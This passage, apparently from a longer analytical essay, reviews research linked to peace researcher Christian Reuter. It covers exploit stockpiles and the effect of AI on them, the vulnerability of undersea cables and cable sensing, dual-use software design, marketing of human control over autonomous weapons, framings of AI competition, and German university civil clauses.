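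The effect of comparing two states' stocks of exploits depends on how much the stocks overlap. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied one private stock and estimated that outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of its flaws in a year. The overlap may be larger between two states that seek exploits for the same kinds of target, but this evidence suggests that a comparison would leave most exploits in place.

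AI has probably changed the calculation since. In 2026 AI models became much better at developing exploits, and states that use similar models to search the same software should find more of the same flaws, which supports the assumption that their stocks overlap. But a state that can replace a lost exploit in days gives up little by disclosing it, and states may find new exploits faster than diplomacy can eliminate old ones. Manufacturers can also use the same models to find and repair flaws without a treaty, which may reduce the stocks more than ExTRUST would.

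### The cables

Attackers can also disrupt the internet physically, for example by damaging an undersea cable with an anchor. In *The digital divide in state vulnerability to submarine communications cable failure*, Franken, Reinhold and colleagues (2022) asked which states would lose their connection if such cables failed. They modelled the network in mid-2020 as 613 cable connections between 169 coastal states and overseas territories.

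They then removed cables in three scenarios. The first removed each territory's highest-capacity cable, as happens when a fishing boat or an anchor damages one. The second removed the top two, as an earthquake on the seabed might, and the third removed the top three to represent planned sabotage. The first scenario completely cut off the 15 highly vulnerable territories, which include the Seychelles, Tonga and the Marshall Islands, because each had a single cable and no land connection. The 28 partly vulnerable territories had few alternatives, and the remaining 126 had enough.

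A country's resilience to cable failures depends on how capacity is divided among its cables as well as on their number. Uruguay had two cables, but the larger carried almost 96% of the capacity. Iceland had three of similar size and would keep about 59% of its capacity after losing the largest. The United States, with 58 connections, would keep nearly 70% after losing its top three. When the only cable to the Northern Mariana Islands broke in 2015, telephone and air traffic collapsed along with the internet, and the territory of 50,000 people suffered 21 million dollars in damage.

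Franken and colleagues conclude that the digital divide between rich and poor countries extends to cables. Four of the 24 least developed countries in the model depended on a single cable with no alternative, compared with one of the 39 developed territories (Gibraltar). The link is plausible, but they overstate its strength. They report a correlation of 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1 (Cramér's V) and call it moderately strong. Applying the standard formula to their table gives about 0.13, which is weak. Many poor countries have several cables, and being a small, remote island seems to matter a great deal.

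The model also treats a cable in a quiet sea the same as one in an earthquake zone, and it cannot account for Samoa's two cables coming ashore in the same town. A 2026 paper by Franken, Reuter and others, *SubSeaCure*, listed by PEASEC, deals with some of this by mapping the risk to Europe's cables on a grid. Franken has also taken the subject to policymakers by co-writing a study for the UN's disarmament research institute on cables as critical infrastructure, described in TU Darmstadt's *New study*.

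In July 2026 Franken, speaking without Reuter, told a workshop on German cable policy that the world sees about 150 to 200 cable faults a year. Most are accidents with fishing gear, anchors or dredgers, and proven sabotage outside open wars is comparatively rare. Operators notice a break quickly, but investigators struggle to show who caused it and whether it was deliberate. Franken therefore asked for patience before blaming a state, and for better monitoring with satellites, ship signals, coastal radar and other sensors. This difficulty qualifies the contrast Reuter drew in 2020 between a hacker and a rocket that satellites can see, because a ship may drag its anchor across a cable in full view and investigators may still not know whether the crew intended the damage.

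The cable can serve as one of those sensors. Engineers send a pulse of light into the fibre and measure the faint light that scatters back from each point along it, a method that NORDUnet's *Turning fiber cables into a scientific sensor* compares to a one-dimensional radar. Vibrations disturb the scattered light, so scientists can use existing cables to study the ocean. The same signal can reveal passing ships, so it can help catch saboteurs and track another country's navy. According to a 2026 news headline on PEASEC's website, the newspaper F.A.Z. and the technology site Golem covered the group's research on this dual use.

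Scientists and security agencies both have a claim on the data. SUBMERSE's *Fiber Optic Sensing Security Architecture* (2025), a white paper from a European research project, proposes that researchers work with it in a protected environment under rules set by the agencies. The International Cable Protection Committee (ICPC) argued in February 2026 that governments should not oblige cable owners to collect ocean data, because the duty could make new cables a worse investment. If this prevented a second cable from being built to a territory that has only one, the territory would lose a lot in exchange for better surveillance of the first.

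## Dual use, military AI and the responsibility of researchers

Undersea cables can be used to detect ships, although the engineers who laid them did not plan for this. Reuter wants software developers to think about such second uses early. In his September 2020 interview with TU Darmstadt, he said that they should design software from the beginning to offer as few opportunities as possible for misuse or use in conflict. For example, developers can exclude certain uses or provide certain modules only in encrypted form. He also wanted them to consider values other than money.

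### Leaving a function out, or locking it

One of his examples was his own group's work on software that analyses social media data and is designed from the outset to rule out misuse, such as tracking individuals. Suppose a fire service wants to know which streets are flooding. The program needs the text, time and place of each post but not the author's name, so its developers can make it delete names as posts arrive. A police force that wanted to track critics of the government would get little from the fire service's database and would have to alter the program and collect the posts again.

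An encrypted module suits a function that some users need. If rescuers sometimes have to follow a missing person's account, for example, the developers could encrypt that function and give the key only to rescuers. Encryption keeps others out, but it does not stop a rescuer from looking up a former partner, and it fails if someone leaks the key.

Reuter concedes that people can easily adapt software to other purposes, which counts against both methods. If the source code is public, a competent programmer can restore a missing function or write a new one. Deleting the names protects better, because the stored posts stay without names even if somebody later changes the program. Design therefore seems to protect fairly well against careless or opportunistic users but poorly against a state with its own programmers, which is usually the more important case for peace research.

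Design also does little to prevent misuse when the harmful function is the product's purpose. Riebe, Schmid and Reuter (2026), in *Creative Uses of IT*, cite FinFisher, German spyware that the Turkish government used in 2016 and 2017 although Germany had not approved the export. Its developers could not have prevented this misuse through design, because the program was made to break into other people's devices. Prevention depended on export controls, which failed in this case.

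Timing is a further difficulty. Riebe and colleagues discuss the Collingridge dilemma, in which developers can change a young technology easily but cannot foresee its effects. Once they see the effects, change has become slow and expensive. Software is a partial exception, because updating it years later is much cheaper than rebuilding a power plant, but users can refuse the update. Riebe and colleagues want developers to assess the risks repeatedly while they work, which is sensible even though it cannot undo the release of earlier versions.

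### What biology could lend

Reuter, Thea Riebe and the philosopher Alfred Nordmann worked on this problem from January 2019 to December 2021 in a project called "IT Research of Concern". The name adapts the life-sciences term "dual-use research of concern", which means research that should bring a clear benefit but that others could easily misapply to do harm. The original plan was to sort existing approaches and then check whether they would transfer to computer science, especially everyday software development (IANUS, 2019).

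Nuclear experts mostly defined dual use by distinguishing civilian from military uses, which made sense while states had a monopoly on the technology. Biology is more accessible, so biologists also worry about terrorists and accidents, and the life sciences offered a definition based on the harm research could do, whoever causes it. Computing is even more accessible than biology. The two definitions can lead to different conclusions. For example, an army's payroll program is military but fairly harmless, while spyware that police use against journalists is civilian but harmful.

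The comparison with biology is weaker on the source of harm. A dangerous virus can kill people if it escapes from a laboratory, but a program that sorts images hurts nobody by itself. Riebe and colleagues report the objection that information technology is too general-purpose to count as dual-use in the way physics, biology and chemistry do. They also note that cyber weapons fall outside the American legal definition of weapons of mass destruction, although sabotage of critical infrastructure could kill many people. Computer scientists would struggle to list dangerous algorithms the way biologists can name pathogens that need special care, because the same image classifier might sort holiday photos or pick out tanks.

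The team therefore worked case by case on AI, cybersecurity, social media analysis and open-source intelligence. According to TU Darmstadt's *IT Research of Concern*, one of the new methods was to study networks of experts. Riebe, Stefka Schmid and Reuter used LinkedIn to measure spillover from the defence sector to civilian sectors, since people who change jobs take their knowledge with them. They also studied how AI spreads between civilian and defence research.

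These methods could help a ministry trace where knowledge travels, but they would not help a programmer decide whether to release a particular module. The LinkedIn study also tracks knowledge leaving the defence sector, while Reuter warns mainly about civilian software entering it. The project came closest to design practice in a 2020 article on autonomous weapons, in which the three researchers connected the United Nations debate on human control with value-sensitive design. In this method, designers find out which values matter to the people involved, look for conflicts among those values and try to build them into the product.

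Governments have also struggled to control general-purpose technology. The United States restricted exports of encryption software after the Second World War, when its uses were mostly military. Then civilians needed encryption for the web, activists undermined the restrictions, and officials exempted mass-market products. AI may be even harder to control. Riebe and colleagues note that the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which states coordinate export controls on dual-use goods, did not yet cover it. They regard the European Union's AI Act as a possible model for other governments, but the Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, and military use is what most concerns peace researchers.

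### Engineers who know the debate

In 2020, Reuter said of computer scientists, "Everyone of us should become aware of these issues." His group was then studying how much such awareness achieves. For *Vision or Threat*, Schwartz, Guntrum and Reuter (2022) interviewed 25 developers, researchers and others working in autonomous driving in Germany. The technology is of military interest because a driverless lorry could carry ammunition to the front without risking a soldier's life.

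Most interviewees knew the general debate about dual use, but few had thought hard about whether an army could use their own work. Schwartz and colleagues attribute this partly to the small scale of each person's research and partly to the complexity of the field, which lets engineers feel detached from what others do with the results. The interviewees hardly ever talked about misuse with their coworkers, and there were no standard guidelines on the risks.

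The three researchers recommend scientific publications, risk education and discussion across disciplines. More discussion would get colleagues talking about these issues, but it would give little extra power to an engineer who works on a small part of a large system. An engineer who improves road-edge detection cannot rule out military use, because army lorries also need to detect the road. Managers decide who may buy the finished system. Riebe and colleagues cite similar findings by Gogoll and others that lawmakers and business managers settle most of the ethical questions, although developers still make some choices with large effects, such as which AI model or database to use.

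Twenty-five interviews are too few to show how common this attitude is in the car industry. They also took place in 2020, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which has probably made military uses harder to overlook. The finding still weakens Reuter's appeal to individual awareness, because most of his interviewees already had that awareness but lacked a procedure for applying it.

### Human control in the sales brochure

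Engineers at defence firms know what their products are for, so in their case the debate is about limits. The most prominent proposal is meaningful human control, the demand that people keep real, informed influence over a weapon's use of force. *Envisioning Human-Machine Interaction in Future Warfare* (Riebe, Gonsior et al., 2024), which Reuter wrote with three colleagues, examines how 20 defence firms present this control when they market autonomous systems.

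They identified three main narratives:

- Autonomy gives armed forces a military advantage.
- Humans will have a particular role in the warfare of the future.
- Humans and machines will work together as a team.

Riebe, Gonsior and colleagues argue that the firms expect rules on human control and adapt these narratives in advance, which also shapes what others expect from such rules. They conclude that nothing suggests people will have meaningful control over these weapons unless someone specifies what such control requires and creates ways to verify it.

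A picture of an operator at a screen doesn't show how much control the operator has. An operator with five minutes, a clear video image and a working abort button can refuse a bad target, but one with three seconds to approve each target for twenty drones probably cannot. A firm could advertise either system as having a human in control. A useful specification would state how much time and information the operator gets and how many weapons one person may supervise. An inspector could then test the system under realistic conditions, although a software update might change the system the following week.

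Marketing is weak evidence about the weapons, since a firm may have a detailed specification that it does not publish. The conclusion allows for this because it concerns what outsiders have reason to believe. *Meaningful human control and complex human-machine assemblages*, in the journal *Ethik und Militär*, is harsher and describes talk of "responsible AI in the military domain" as an evasive manoeuvre by major powers, armed forces and the arms industry.

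Reuter's position on military AI comes almost entirely from joint work, such as the study of defence firms. He does not appear to have said publicly, on his own, whether states should ban autonomous weapons. The emphasis on specifications and verification fits his work on cyber weapons, where he and his colleagues also looked for something an outsider could check.

### An arms race or an innovation race?

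In *Arms Race or Innovation Race?*, Schmid, Lambach and colleagues (2025) propose the term "geopolitical innovation race" for competition in AI, meaning a contest for technological leadership in a networked global economy. They studied government documents from China, the United States and the European Union, and reject the "arms race" metaphor that politicians and journalists often use. Reuter is again one of four authors.

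In an arms race, one side's gain in security is the other's loss. Competitors in innovation can sell to each other, use each other's research and both end up richer. The four researchers support their term with four findings:

- All three governments are open to zero-sum approaches, in which one side wins what the other loses, and to positive-sum approaches, in which both can gain.
- They organise the actors involved differently, according to their national cultures of innovation.
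- They give priority to economics and status as well as security.
- They leave open how people should interpret AI.

The third finding damages the metaphor most, because a government that wants better exports and more prestige is not arming. The fourth also matters, because states in a missile race know what a missile is, while "AI" in a government strategy can mean a translation program or a guidance system.

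People who stress military competition can reasonably reply that published strategies tend to make competition look more economic than it is, because governments write them partly to attract investors and reassure voters, and keep their most important military plans secret. Dual use strengthens this objection, since a country that leads in civilian AI can use the same chips, engineers and models for its armed forces. A rival's military planners would be unwise to relax just because the original motive was commercial. The United States has also restricted exports of advanced chips to China partly on military grounds, which looks more like denying a rival weapons than like ordinary trade policy.

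Schmid, Lambach and colleagues conclude that the three powers intertwine security and economic interests and keep turning innovation into geopolitics, so they do not treat the innovation race as harmless. The disagreement is therefore mostly about which motive dominates. Documents alone cannot settle this, and military budgets and deployments would be better evidence. If one side reliably fields new AI weapons soon after the other does, the term "arms race" fits at least that part of the competition. Although either kind of race can reward haste, the choice of term affects the remedy. Arms controllers would try to negotiate limits between rivals, while people who see an innovation race would look more to trade rules, technical standards and research cooperation.

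Schmid has also studied such documents without Reuter. In *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Schmid, Pham and Ferl found that the American, Chinese and EU documents all present AI as a capability that serves society and geopolitical interests, with risks that governments can manage. This shared optimism may make cooperation easier, but it also gives governments little reason for restraint.

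CNTR, the arms control research cluster in which Reuter jointly leads the group on military AI, follows the weapons more closely. The 2025 edition of its annual *CNTR Monitor* covered recent drone developments and compared the technology preferences of several states, according to idw. It concentrated on technologies already in use or about to be, and included recommendations for policymakers. PEASEC listed 5 November as the launch date for the 2026 edition. The monitors are the cluster's joint work, so their recommendations are not necessarily Reuter's.

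### Darmstadt's civil clause

Universities can also set limits for their researchers. Lederer, Nordmann and Reuter (2018) recall in *IANUS im FiF und darüber hinaus* that when scientists founded IANUS in the 1980s, even a technical university still expected its researchers to leave values out of their work. They describe founding it as practically breaking a taboo. Darmstadt's computer science students were less reserved, and in 1986 their council's mascot was a baby holding an assault rifle.

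TU Darmstadt first committed itself to non-military research in 1973, but that commitment was about who paid for the research. In 2012 its senate adopted a civil clause, under which research, teaching and studies "exclusively pursue peaceful goals and serve civilian purposes". By 2024, 76 German universities had such clauses. Many were declarations without a procedure, but Darmstadt agreed on a procedure in 2014.

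Researchers there work through eight questions. They consider whether the project is basic research, whether its intent is peaceful and whether its purpose is civilian. They also state whether the funder belongs to the military or sells to it, whether they might become dependent on that funder, and whether military secrecy could delay or prevent publication. If a project raises concern, the ethics committee votes on a recommendation to the university's administration.

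The questionnaire gives engineers the opportunity for discussion that Schwartz and colleagues found missing in autonomous driving. It is also quite permissive. One question is whether a project with a possible military purpose serves something other than protection, supply, intelligence or immediate defence, which suggests that those four are more acceptable. Intelligence is a broad category, because software that recognises vehicles in reconnaissance images can also help select them as targets. Riebe and colleagues acknowledge that civil clauses do not prevent all military-related research. They value the questionnaire as a way to start a discussion but do not report how many projects it has changed.

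Reuter discussed the clause in public on 29 October 2025, at an event on Hiroshima and the responsibility of science, with the physicists Franz Fujara and Robin Mentel. TU Darmstadt's announcement, *80 years since Hiroshima and the responsibility of science* (2025), described how individual scientists lost influence as the Manhattan Project went on and finally yielded to military logic. The second half of the evening covered the blurring line between civilian and military research today. Almost 200 people took part, according to PEASEC's *Demokratie gestalten*. The announcement gives the organisers' view and does not commit Reuter to a position on the clause's future.

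The same caution applies to FONAS, the association of technical peace researchers. PEASEC advertised the association's meeting on dual-use funding and the future of civil clauses, held in Berlin on 1 December 2025. FONAS had already taken a position on these issues in a statement in February 2025. Riebe and Jürgen Altmann summarise that statement in their section of *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses at universities* (Altmann, Amaldi and colleagues, 2025). Reuter is not an author of that paper.

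FONAS wants to keep civilian and military research apart and to strengthen the clauses. It mainly argues that if universities drop the clauses while militarily useful work offers more money and better careers, each scientist has to refuse such work alone and give up those benefits. FONAS also expects secrecy rules to shut out foreign researchers and hinder cooperation. An experience from the particle physics laboratory CERN makes that fear plausible. John Ellis, a physicist writing in the same paper, recalls a visit to a possible partner that ended early after the hosts revealed that they worked on military lasers.

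### The case for working with the military

The case against the clauses starts from dual use, which also worries Reuter. The Wissenschaftsrat (2025) observed in a May position paper that research increasingly has dual use built into it, especially in AI, biotechnology and quantum technology. If a navigation system works equally well in a rescue drone and an attack drone, a university cannot keep its research civilian by declaring it so. The council also described a world with more confrontation between states, more autocracies and an eroding liberal order.

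acatech, Germany's academy of science and engineering, argues that strict separation wastes synergies in AI and other fields. Knowledge will leak between the two sides anyway, so it would be better to coordinate the exchange than to leave it to chance. An open partnership could have rules and people who answer for them, which is more than anyone can say of a paper that a foreign army downloads.

There is also a moral argument against the clauses. A democracy that faces attack needs air defence, secure communications and drones, and its soldiers may die if these are poor. Riebe and colleagues accept that the German armed forces have democratic legitimacy and need equipment for self-defence. A university that enjoys this protection but declines to contribute leaves the work, and any guilt, to others. Some lawyers also doubt that the clauses are constitutional. Altmann and colleagues report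 that a joint committee of Germany's main research funder and its national academy of sciences believes certain clauses may violate the freedom of research, depending on their wording and legal status.

These are strong reasons to let willing researchers work on defence, but weaker reasons to abolish every clause. If civilian knowledge flows so easily to the military, the armed forces already get much of it without a contract, so the clauses hinder them less than critics suggest and offer less protection than supporters hope. The clauses can still control secrecy, dependence on military funders and projects with an openly military aim. For these, a procedure like Darmstadt's seems more useful than a total ban or no rule at all, provided the university publishes what it does with the answers.

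### Policy in late 2026

German policy has moved towards cooperation between civilian and military researchers. In its 2025 coalition agreement, the federal government promised to remove obstacles to such cooperation and to dual-use research. According to a Bundestag document, the parties also want to expand peace and conflict research, so a field like Reuter's could benefit from the same programme. In October 2025, Wolfgang Liebert of BOKU University in Vienna told the Bundestag that a research ministry paper from the previous year amounted to a plan to revive dual-use funding and bypass the clauses.

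German states differ sharply on military research at universities. A 2024 Bavarian law pushes universities to cooperate with the armed forces and prohibits civil clauses, while Bremen and Thuringia have such clauses in their higher education laws, according to the trade union ver.di.

Some universities are also redefining their own position on security research. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) grew partly out of a nuclear research centre that had one of Germany's first civil clauses, from 1956. According to KIT's *It's important to have this discussion* (2026), its executive board published a position paper in April 2026 that commits the institute to contributing to internal and external security, with critical reflection and on an ethical basis. In Darmstadt, PEASEC helped organise an internal discussion in February 2026 about which security-related research the university does.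 The university invited professors, young researchers and other staff, with Malte Göttsche as moderator (TU Darmstadt, 2026).
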